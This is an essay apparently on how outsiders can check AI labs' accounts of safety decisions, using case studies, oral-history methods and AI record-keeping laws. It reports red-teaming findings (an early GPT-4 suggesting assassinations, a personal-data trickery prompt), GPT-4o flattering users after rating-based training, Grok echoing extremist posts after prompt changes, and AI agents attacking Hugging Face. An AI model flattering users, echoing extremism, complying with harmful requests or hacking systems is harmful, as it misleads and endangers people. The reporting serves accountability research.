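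Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. If Google had been waiting for its model to meet a fixed safety standard, either the model improved a lot that winter or the standard changed. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Alba and Love, 2023) reported that some employees who tested Bard had begged the company not to launch it. It also reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's work on responsible AI, had overruled a risk evaluation in which her team had called Bard unready. Gennai replied that the decision hadn't been hers alone, and that senior leaders had chosen to go ahead with a limited, experimental release.

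Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave a less flattering explanation at Stanford in December 2025. He said that Google had invested too little in the technology and had been too scared to release chatbots because they say dumb things. His account supports the claim that caution about safety was one reason for the delay, but it adds neglect as another. Checking whether safety alone would have been enough to stop a launch would require the executives' papers from 2020 and 2021.

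### Six months of testing GPT-4

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said it had spent six months making the model safer. Altman repeated the claim on 16 May before a US Senate subcommittee, where he argued for government licensing of the most powerful models. He testified that OpenAI had spent "over six months" on evaluations, tests for dangerous capabilities and external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave.

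The GPT-4 system card supports the length of time. According to the card, the model finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its release. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI gives the period as eight months, which is slightly too long. Altman gave the shorter figure in his testimony.

The end of the period is less clear. Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to some users on 7 February 2023 and confirmed five weeks later that it had been running on GPT-4. By 7 February, OpenAI had been testing the model for about six months. Microsoft's test in India came earlier. So "before we released GPT-4" is accurate for OpenAI's launch, but some members of the public were using the model before then.

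The claim also doesn't establish how much work was done during those months. Nathan Labenz, who ran a company that used OpenAI's models, described the early part in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (2023). He received access to an early GPT-4 by email in August 2022, which independently supports the starting date. He then joined the red team and, by his account, tested the model for two months, working 80 hours a week without pay.

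Labenz was unimpressed by the process. He recalled that there were about 30 participants, that only half of them were engaged, and that most had little skill at prompting. OpenAI gave them little guidance or feedback. The first version of the model he tested tried to satisfy any request. When he played an activist who wanted to slow AI down, it suggested assassinating leading people in the field and named some. Late in the project, OpenAI supplied a version it expected to refuse dangerous requests, but that version still answered a question about how to kill as many people as possible.

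OpenAI's own documents support much of this. The system card includes a very similar question about killing people, and shows that an early version of GPT-4 answered it while the launched version refused. OpenAI also disclosed that the Alignment Research Center, the outside group that tested whether GPT-4 could act autonomously, did not have access to the final model. OpenAI deserves credit for both disclosures, because few people outside the company could have discovered either fact.

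The system card refers to more than 50 outside experts, while Labenz remembered about 30. Both figures could be right, since OpenAI removed him from the project after about two months and could have recruited others later. He had told a member of OpenAI's board about his concerns, and the company said it was dropping him for talking to outsiders. His account contradicts any suggestion that the external testing was thorough from the start, but it provides little evidence about the period between his removal and March, when he could no longer see what was happening.

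Labenz published his essay in November 2023, a year after these events and just after the board had dismissed Altman. He wrote that he had supported GPT-4's release and that OpenAI had since earned "a lot of trust". He was particularly reassured that it tested its safety training on ChatGPT, which used a weaker model, before launching GPT-4. These concessions make him more believable, since he might have been expected to resent OpenAI, but he is the only source for his conversation with the board member.

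Anyone with the right prompt and access to the old versions of GPT-4 could have tested one of his criticisms without relying on his memory. He wrote that a prompt he had first used on the red team, which told the model to trick someone into revealing personal information, had worked on every version of GPT-4 until GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for disallowed content. Both findings can be true, since a large average improvement can leave particular gaps, but the Senate heard only about the improvement.

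Altman's statement was therefore accurate about how long the safety work lasted, but it gave an incomplete picture of how good that work was. A senator could have asked how many people worked on safety each month, which problems they found, and whether any result could have delayed the launch. Labenz had asked OpenAI whether it had set conditions for release, and the company declined to tell him.

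### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and endorsing bad decisions, a fault researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April), was that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback from users. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May), was much more specific. OpenAI wrote that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Automated tests and a small user trial had looked good, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it now called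 "the wrong call".

Outsiders could check several of these statements, and the public evidence supports them. Users' posts confirm the dates. OpenAI also said that it had changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation, late on Sunday 27 April as a temporary fix. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) uses extracted copies of the prompt from before and after the change. The old version contained an instruction to match the user's tone, and the new one an instruction to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

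Seven months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They reported that users in the trial preferred the update, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily, but that the team responsible for the model's personality had warned that it felt off. This confirms OpenAI's most damaging admission, that it launched the update despite its own testers' doubts.

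The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The Times reported that the team objected that the model was too eager to validate users with over-the-top language, and that employees had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they called HH sycophantic before the launch, OpenAI's statement was wrong. But after seeing what the update did, the employees may have come to remember their warning as clearer than it was, as John Dean did with his warning to Nixon. The dated messages in the Slack channel would settle the matter, but nobody has released them, so OpenAI's claim remains disputed but not disproved.

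OpenAI's claim that it launched the update because users liked it is partly supported. The reason sounds more commercial in the Times account, since people who return every day are valuable to the company. Both accounts may describe the same test results. OpenAI's post mentioned positive signals from users but didn't say that one of them was how often people came back, which would have helped readers judge the decision.

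### xAI and Grok's instructions

Users of the social network X can summon xAI's chatbot, Grok, into public conversations. On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts on unrelated subjects such as baseball. The next day xAI said somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share files and every change is recorded.

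xAI's explanation that somebody had changed the prompt fits the public evidence. The replies began suddenly and kept returning to one topic, which would be hard to explain as an ordinary model error. But xAI didn't name the person or publish its logs, so outsiders can't check its claim that the change was unauthorised. They can't use the GitHub history either, because it began after the incident.

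The GitHub history was more useful two months later, when Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on 8 July. The history showed that xAI had added an instruction on 6 July that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and had deleted it on 8 July. Journalists could read the change within hours without a source inside the company.

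On 12 July, xAI apologised and gave a different cause. It said an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. It quoted some of them, including ones to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. According to xAI, these had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts.

xAI's explanation fits the timing of many of the worst posts, which fell within the stated period ending at about 3 p.m. on 8 July. But Ha (2025), in a TechCrunch report on the apology, cited the historian Angus Johnston, who pointed out that in one widely shared thread Grok introduced the antisemitism itself and kept it up while users objected. On 6 July, before the update that xAI blamed, Grok had also made comments about Jewish executives controlling Hollywood. Echoing extremist users therefore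 does not fully explain Grok's behaviour, though the old instructions may still have made it much worse.

xAI's apology also revealed a weakness in its own check. The instructions that it blamed had not been in the prompt it published on GitHub. Anyone relying on the published file in early July would have had an incomplete picture of what Grok was being told. xAI deserves credit for quoting the missing instructions, because outsiders had no other way to learn about them, and with the wording in hand they could try similar instructions on the model and see what it did. They could not reproduce the rest of the software that fed posts to Grok.

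### Why incident reports are easier to test

| Claim | When the lab first made it publicly | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic kept an early Claude private in 2022 | About a year later | Supported |
| Anthropic did so to avoid starting a race | Hinted at after a year, explicit after two | Uncheckable |
| Google withheld Meena partly for safety | At the time | Supported |
| OpenAI worked on GPT-4 for over six months before release | At release | Supported |
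| OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts | A week later | Supported |
| Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing | A week later | Disputed by employees |
| The May change to Grok's prompt was unauthorised | A day later | Uncheckable |
| In July, Grok was echoing extremist users | Four days later | Contradicted as a full explanation |

The quick reports weren't always more accurate. There was evidence against two of the four claims that labs made within a week, and it could be found because the claims were specific enough to check. xAI gave a start time, a duration and the text of the instructions, which could all be compared with posts that people had already saved. A statement that Anthropic was worried about a race can't be checked this way.

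A quick report also comes out while evidence is still easy to find. Users remember what they saw, links work, and employees haven't yet told the story many times. But a company writing within days may not have finished its investigation and will want to calm its customers. OpenAI's second post was better than its first largely because its staff had three more days to work on it. Readers should treat a first report as provisional and give a lab credit for correcting it.

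Besides speed, these cases differ in how much evidence outsiders can see. Thousands of users can see a faulty chatbot's mistakes, but a lab that holds a model back has little to show outsiders to support its reasons, even if they were good.

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Amodei defended Anthropic's approach by saying that it had held back its model Mythos for four months for safety. The release date is public, but to check the claim, outsiders also need to know when the model was ready, who could use it in the meantime and what work Anthropic did before widening access. A dated test report showing a problem that the company then fixed would support the claim. If the report showed no such problem and the company had been short of computing power to serve customers, the four months would look more like an ordinary product delay.

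## Oral history as an independent check

Reasons that nobody wrote down survive only in the memories of the people who were there. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, notes that many of the field's ideas "exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI labs". The problem is older than AI labs. Hoyle's *Oral History* quotes the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., who wrote that a statesman with something urgent and secret to convey will telephone rather than send a letter.

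Oral historians record long, open-ended interviews with people who took part in events and deposit them in an archive for others to use. The interviewer usually reads the relevant documents first. In the American Institute of Physics' *Preservation Week*, an interviewer describes meeting each speaker beforehand to explain the likely topics and the restrictions they could place on the recording. The University of Edinburgh's *Oral Histories* describes a project on the history of AI at Edinburgh, which recorded Geoffrey Hinton among others in 2024. Speakers signed a consent form and later corrected their transcripts. Many archives also let a speaker keep the interview closed for an agreed period, called an embargo.

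An oral historian can spend an hour on what happened the week before a decision, and later readers can examine the whole exchange. By contrast, a journalist usually needs a story soon, chooses the quotations and keeps the notes, as with the New Yorker interviews about OpenAI, and a lawyer asks questions to win a case. But the person interviewed for an oral history isn't under oath and may cut an awkward sentence from the transcript. An archive can limit the effect of such cuts by keeping every version. For example, the University of Edinburgh's file *Transcripts of Noreen's interview with Charles Weiner* holds two transcripts of a 1977 interview with the geneticist Noreen Murray, one with her annotations, and emails about it from 2004.

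### Charles Weiner's recordings of the recombinant DNA debate

Charles Weiner, a historian of science at MIT, recorded a dispute about the safety of recombinant DNA while it was still going on. Biologists had learned in the early 1970s to make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different species. Nobody knew whether the resulting organisms could spread disease. In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and other leading biologists called for a voluntary pause on some experiments. The following February, 155 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety guidelines.

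Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, traces how Weiner's collection grew. It began with a tape from November 1974, three months before the Asilomar conference, on which the biologist David Baltimore told an MIT audience that scientists were "stuck between self-interest of scientists and the public interest". From 1975 to 1979, Weiner and his colleague Rae Goodell interviewed 122 people, including researchers, the officials who wrote the rules, activists and reporters. Of the 122, 36 had been at Asilomar. Weiner and Goodell also gathered about 5,000 documents and recorded meetings and hearings as they happened. Speakers approved their transcripts before the archive released them.

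"Why wait thirty or forty years to interview someone?" Weiner wrote. The people he interviewed didn't yet know whether the recombinant DNA experiments would turn out to be safe, so they couldn't fit their stories to the outcome. Other historians waited longer. The University of California's interviews with Stanley Cohen, who helped to invent gene cloning, date from 1995 (Cohen, 2009, *Science, Biotechnology, and Recombinant DNA*), and its Regional Oral History Office interviewed Berg in 1997. By then, recombinant DNA had become the basis of an industry and Berg had won a Nobel Prize.

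Some of Weiner's recordings also provided a check on official records. In June 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for riskier recombinant DNA experiments. The council hired stenographers, and Weiner and his students filmed the proceedings. Weiner told the biologist Ruth Hubbard, one of the witnesses, that they had compared the stenographers' transcript with the film and found it "filled with inaccuracies". A historian with only the transcript would have had no reason to doubt it.

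### What the usual story of Asilomar leaves out

Scientists often cite Asilomar as proof that they can govern themselves. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, calls it a "near-mythic" precedent in which researchers accept responsibility, win public trust and secure the benefits of a new technology. *Self-Regulation of Science* uses Asilomar this way, attributing decades of successful self-regulation to researchers' willingness to pause exciting experiments. This claim about Asilomar's lesson depends partly on what the scientists there chose to discuss.

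*The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) recounts that Baltimore opened the Asilomar meeting by calling recombinant DNA possibly "the most potent technology for biological warfare" and then ruled the subject out of discussion. One working group had drafted a call for an international treaty against altering microbes for military purposes. The historian Susan Wright, who drew heavily on Weiner's collection, found from tapes of the final session that participants repeatedly tried to add a statement that some experiments should never be done. Berg and Baltimore resisted. The meeting settled on Berg's wording, that some experiments should not be done with "the type of containment available today", which dropped the reference to military use and left open whether scientists might do those experiments later.

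The tapes also record Baltimore explaining at the time that the organisers had deliberately left out the weapons statement because participants disagreed about whether it raised a practical question or a philosophical one about freedom of inquiry. The Soviet Union had already started a secret programme to apply recombinant DNA to weapons. The organisers couldn't have known about it, and a statement from Asilomar might not have stopped it. But anyone who cites the meeting as a success should say that it dealt successfully with laboratory accidents and set deliberate misuse aside.

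Interviews can also help explain why somebody was absent. Niels Jerne, a prominent Danish immunologist, agreed to join the organising committee but took no part in its work and didn't attend the meeting. The official report said only that he had been unable to come. Two weeks after the meeting, Jerne wrote to Berg that he had been in bed with a fever and hadn't wanted people to know. John Tooze, a senior official of the European Molecular Biology Organization, gave a different explanation in March 1976, the month Weiner interviewed him. He recalled that Jerne had telephoned with several excuses, including a possible trip to Japan, and had said that "the whole damn thing was wrong".

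Tooze was vague about the circumstances, and Jerne's letter was written closer to the event. However, a fever in late February wouldn't explain why Jerne had done nothing for the committee in January. Cobb suspects that the illness was at least partly an excuse. Both reasons may be true, and the interview is valuable mainly because it raises a possibility that readers would never have inferred from the letter and the official report. Historians may need similar interviews to supplement an AI lab's announcement that a safety researcher left "to pursue other projects".

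Weiner's interviewees could be frank about motives. The Harvard biologist Mark Ptashne, who supported the research, told him that the scientists' first public warning, in 1973, was "more of a political statement than anything, in retrospect". But Ptashne was speaking in hindsight, to an interviewer who wanted to show that science and politics can't be separated.

The critics' absence from Asilomar also has a mixed explanation, since the organisers neglected their views but the critics had their own reasons to stay away. Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, said a year later that most participants had read a paper from the radical group Science for the People and thrown it away. Jonathan King, a member of the group, said that attending would have been "a set-up" for one left-winger among 150 people.

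Leber argues that Weiner's collection corrected an old myth but created a new one. Weiner and Goodell had so much material on the Cambridge hearings that later historians who relied on it presented Cambridge as the democratic opposite of Asilomar. But the city had used citizens' committees before, Harvard was already close to approving the laboratory, and much of the hearing was an argument between two groups of scientists. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, told Goodell in 1977 that he had "played Frankenstein to the high heavens" because reporters wanted it. Goodell pointed out in 1979 that a legend was forming. An archive of AI labs could mislead in the same way if it held fifty interviews about the firing of Sam Altman and two about Google's routine release reviews.

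### Kuhn, Hoddeson and rehearsed stories

People who have told a story many times tend to repeat it to an interviewer. The historian Thomas Kuhn met this problem between 1961 and 1964, when he interviewed the physicists who had created quantum theory, including Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg. He wanted to reconstruct the steps that led to their discoveries, but most of those steps had happened more than thirty years earlier, and the physicists were disappointing witnesses.

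Kuhn's difficulty came partly from the kind of question he asked. A physicist might remember publishing a result and defending it at a conference, but not a mistaken idea he tried one afternoon in 1925, because the correct theory had since replaced it in his mind. Staff at an AI lab could similarly remember the safeguard they adopted and forget the alternatives they rejected. The interviews also showed that a historian helps create the source by choosing what to ask, so an archive should keep the questions along with the answers.

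The physics historian Lillian Hoddeson, author of the chapter *The conflict of memories and documents* (2006), distinguished the "mask" a speaker presents to the world from the "face" behind it. In Leber's summary, she thought an interviewer could get past the mask by using documents skilfully and by mixing closeness with distance, and cooperation with confrontation. A letter the speaker hasn't seen for decades may bring back details that aren't part of the practised story.

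Suppose an interviewer has a message in which an engineer asked for another week of testing before a launch. She might first ask the executive who approved the launch to describe that week, and only then show him the message and ask what he remembers about it. If he mentions the request before seeing the message, he has confirmed it independently. If he mentions it only afterwards, he may remember it or may just be repeating what he read. If his account conflicts with the message, the message isn't necessarily right, since he may know that the engineer withdrew the request by telephone an hour later.

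Hoddeson's method can lose interviewers the trust they depend on, because a speaker who feels ambushed may end the conversation. It also requires documents. Weiner had 36,000 pages, but an outsider interviewing AI lab staff today might have only a few blog posts and whatever a court has unsealed.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Staff may also be willing to talk but not free to. On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, declined to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

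Altman answered on X the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so. He said the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he "did not know this was happening" but should have. He added that the company had been correcting its exit paperwork for about a month.

Four days later, Piper published details of the documents. Altman's signature was on the April 2023 incorporation papers for the company that managed employees' equity, and the papers gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel that equity. Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, had signed a termination letter under which an employee had to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested equity. Kwon said that the team had caught the problem about a month earlier and that the delay was his responsibility.

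The documents show that Altman had approved the powers, but not that he had read the clauses or knew how staff were using them. Chief executives sign long legal papers that they haven't read closely, so his statement is in doubt but not disproved. The best evidence against it would be an email in which someone explained the clauses to him or asked him about a particular departure. It is harder to explain Kwon's letter by a lack of close reading, because the letter stated the threat in a few lines.

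OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former employees from them, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual. It did not release anyone from the duty to protect confidential information.

If the agreements required former employees to keep quiet about both the company and the agreements themselves, their silence before 2024 was not a sign that they were content. Those who did speak were disproportionately people who had refused to sign, often at great expense and because they had strong objections. An oral history compiled in 2023 would therefore have been unusually critical if it drew only on people able to talk, and unusually friendly if it relied on signatories' public statements.

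### What whistleblower laws protect

Whistleblower laws have become stronger since then, but they mainly protect people who report to regulators, not to historians. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from silencing or punishing employees who work on serious safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. The US Securities and Exchange Commission forbids companies to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it. Federal law also lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime.

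From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act extends EU whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. Those rules can protect people who go public, but mostly when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

An employee who wants to tell a university archive why a lab postponed a model in 2025 would usually fall outside all of these laws, because the explanation reveals no violation and the archive isn't a regulator. The lab could still sue for breach of confidence. An oral history project would therefore need a written waiver from each lab, allowing present and former staff to discuss named decisions. The lab could reasonably exclude model weights, security details and customers' data. If it also excluded disagreements among staff, the waiver would be of little use.

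### The Boston College tapes

An archive's promise of secrecy can fail even if everyone there means to keep it. Between 2001 and 2006, interviewers for Boston College recorded former members of paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland talking about the conflict there. The speakers understood that their tapes would stay closed until they died. The college's contract with the project's director, the journalist Ed Moloney, limited confidentiality to what American law allowed, but the form the speakers signed didn't mention this limit.

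In 2011 the US government subpoenaed tapes on behalf of the British authorities, who were investigating the 1972 abduction and murder of Jean McConville in Belfast. Moloney and one of the interviewers, Anthony McIntyre, fought the subpoenas and lost. In 2013 the college won an appeal that cut the number of interviews it had to hand over from 85 to 11, including some with people who were still alive.

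The tapes proved poor evidence. In 2019 a Belfast judge refused to let prosecutors use them against Ivor Bell, a veteran republican, and the jury acquitted him on the judge's direction. The judge thought that McIntyre, a former member of the Irish Republican Army, was biased against its former political allies. He also reasoned that a speaker promised secrecy until death is free to tell the truth but equally free to lie and settle scores. Any long embargo has this problem, because nobody can challenge the speaker while it lasts.

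AI labs are unlikely to face a murder inquiry, but they often face civil lawsuits. A court has already ordered OpenAI to give copyright plaintiffs the depositions from Elon Musk's case, and the same plaintiffs might want an archive's recordings if they knew about them. An honest archive would tell speakers in the consent form that it will resist a subpoena as far as the law allows but may lose. Some will then say less, but that is better than persuading them to talk with a promise the archive can't keep.

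### How an AI project could work

Several existing projects cover part of this subject, but none is an archive of labs' safety decisions. The Edinburgh interviews concern university research, and *Big Picture AI Safety* was about experts' views of future risk. Dwarkesh Patel's book *The Scaling Era* (2025) draws on interviews with Mark Zuckerberg, Demis Hassabis and more than a dozen other people who build AI or run the companies. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Between Hype and History*, Patel is "open-minded, if not sympathetic" to their work and mostly asks about their ideas and what will happen next. His interviews will still be useful later as records of what these people expected and when.

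An independent project could start by choosing which decisions to study, such as every major model release by five labs in one year, before anyone knows which will become controversial. For each decision, it could interview the person who approved the release, someone who ran the tests, someone who argued for a different choice, and someone who attended the meetings without a stake in the result. The project should find these people through documents and other interviewees' suggestions, not only through a list supplied by the lab. Ten decisions with six interviewees each would mean interviewing 60 people, about half as many as Weiner and Goodell did.

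An oral history should also include outsiders and critics. NC State University Libraries' *Archiving Agricultural Genetic Engineering and Society (AAGES) Oral Histories 2012-2018* (2019) lists an interview with Ignacio Chapela, a biologist known for criticizing genetically modified crops. Publishing how many people in each role declined to be interviewed would let readers judge whether the speakers were mostly loyal staff or people who had left angry.

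Each speaker could give two interviews. The first would be within a few weeks of the decision, before memories have had time to become more flattering, and would include a question about what the speaker expects to happen. The second would be two or three years later. If someone says in the first interview that the model was probably safe, and in the second that they had always been worried, readers could see that the account changed and which version came first.

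Embargoes on interviews should end on fixed dates. The American Institute of Physics released its interviews with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, in 2026, nearly 60 years after recording them (AIP Foundation, 2026, *Celebrating the Public Release of Oppenheimer's Oral Histories*). A delay that long is fine for biography but useless for deciding how to regulate a technology that changes every few months. Columbia University was much faster with its oral history of Barack Obama's presidency. It conducted more than 450 interviews between 2019 and 2023 and opened the full archive in February 2026 (Columbia University, 2026, *Complete Obama Presidency Oral History Archive Is Now Available*).

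For AI labs, a three-year embargo might be a reasonable default, with longer closure only for passages that describe a security weakness that still exists. The archive could publish the speaker's role, the date and the subjects covered immediately, so people would know the interview existed. A speaker should be able to open an interview early, but the lab shouldn't be able to extend the embargo. Otherwise the lab could cite a decision in a policy debate while keeping its staff's accounts of that decision closed.

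The Columbia project also shows how hard full independence is. The university paid for the work, but the Obama Foundation had selected the institute that did it. An oral history of AI labs could take money from universities and foundations with no stake in the labs. It could also use interviewers with different views and give them the same documents and opening questions, since a sympathetic interviewer might help an executive relax and a sceptical one might notice when the executive avoids a question.

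## Retention rules and what organisations do under them

An interviewer can show an executive an old message only if the lab still has it. A retention rule is a law or policy that sets which records an organisation must keep, in what form and for how long. Without such a rule, a private company in the United States can generally delete its internal messages when it likes, unless it expects a lawsuit or an investigation. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on AI labs' safety records. These laws cover policies and test results in some detail but hardly cover the discussions that lead to a decision.

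### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, protects some whistleblowers at AI labs. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

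A large developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it. If it makes a "material modification" to the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The Act doesn't define that phrase, as Zhu points out, and a justification needn't list every change. With each new model, the developer must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It also has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The public can't request these internal-use summaries, because the Act exempts the documents from California's public records law.

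The Act's only retention rule covers redactions. A developer may black out trade secrets and security details in the documents it publishes, but must then keep the unredacted information for five years. The Act doesn't clearly require anyone to keep the full assessment behind a published summary, and it has no rule about keeping minutes, drafts or messages.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, about how the developer manages that risk, and about whether a large developer follows its framework. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who misremembers a decision and doesn't check the files might be speaking in good faith but not reasonably, so the ban could apply to some honest errors.

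The ban on false statements would not cover OpenAI's 2025 explanation of GPT-2, even if it were false, because GPT-2 was far too small to count as a frontier model. It could cover a lab's false claim that it had delayed a 2026 model because the model might help people make biological weapons. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to it.

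### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's duties, including the five-year rule for redacted information and the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contacts every two years. Public.Law's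 *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* lists a penalty of $1,000 for each day they leave false information in the statement uncorrected.

An earlier version of the Act had a stronger retention rule, which the amended version does not include. As Alston & Bird described it, developers would have had to keep their written safety protocols for as long as a model was in use and for five years afterwards. Researchers would then have depended less on the Internet Archive for old frameworks.

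Lawmakers had also removed a requirement to hire outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the final Act lets the state's Department of Financial Services consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". Another bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, covers outside firms that would verify whether a developer follows its framework. Illinois has passed a law similar to California's and New York's, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

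### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU comes closest to requiring a record of the decision itself. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. The Code is voluntary, and a company that signs it can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that withdraws still has to comply with the Act.

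Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) agree to write a Model Report before they put a model on the market. The report must explain in detail why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would undermine that judgement. It must also describe how the company decided to go ahead, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The company normally sends the report to the EU's AI Office by the release date, redacting only what national security law requires.

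The AI Office therefore gets a dated statement of the company's reasons before anyone knows how the release will turn out. The company can't later replace those reasons without contradicting a document that officials hold. But because it writes the report for a regulator, it has an incentive to leave out a commercial deadline or an engineer's objections. The Code guards better against selective reporting of test results, because the report must include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test.

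The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces part of the Code, gives two main retention periods. Companies must keep descriptions of a model's design, tests and safeguards for ten years after its release, and records of serious incidents for at least five. They must also "keep track of" the "key decisions" in their risk assessments, but the Code sets no period for this. They can wait to compile the information until the AI Office asks for it.

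A lab could therefore write its explanation of a 2026 decision in 2029. The explanation may be excellent if the lab works from dated minutes, but if it asks whoever still works there, the AI Office will get an account with all the usual problems of self-accounts. The Code warns that information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of it, but doesn't apply the same reasoning to decisions.

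The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The Commission can impose these fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" answers to a formal request, even if the company was only negligent. Including incomplete answers is important because many of the faults in labs' accounts are omissions. But this provision applies to answers given to the Commission, not to what a lab writes on its blog.

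| | California | New York, from 2027 | EU, for companies that sign the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish; justify material changes within 30 days | Same | Give to the AI Office, with a changelog for each update |
| Test results | Publish summaries | Same | Give full relevant results to the AI Office; keep descriptions for ten years |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days; keep records for five years |
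| How the company decided to release a model | No specific record | No specific record | Describe in the Model Report; keep track of key decisions |
| Minutes, drafts and messages | No rule | No rule | No specific rule |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

### Enforcement in 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", and that companies generally have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

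In February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group argued that OpenAI hadn't applied the safeguards against deceptive behaviour that its own framework required for the model. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that its wording had been ambiguous (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim*, 2026). The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. SB 53 doesn't require OpenAI to keep any internal messages from before the release about how staff interpreted the clause, though these would help to show whether OpenAI's reading came before or after the complaint.

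A more serious incident followed in July, when AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply. Most of the Act's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, so a company can suffer a serious hack without having to report it.

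California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims. But the title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

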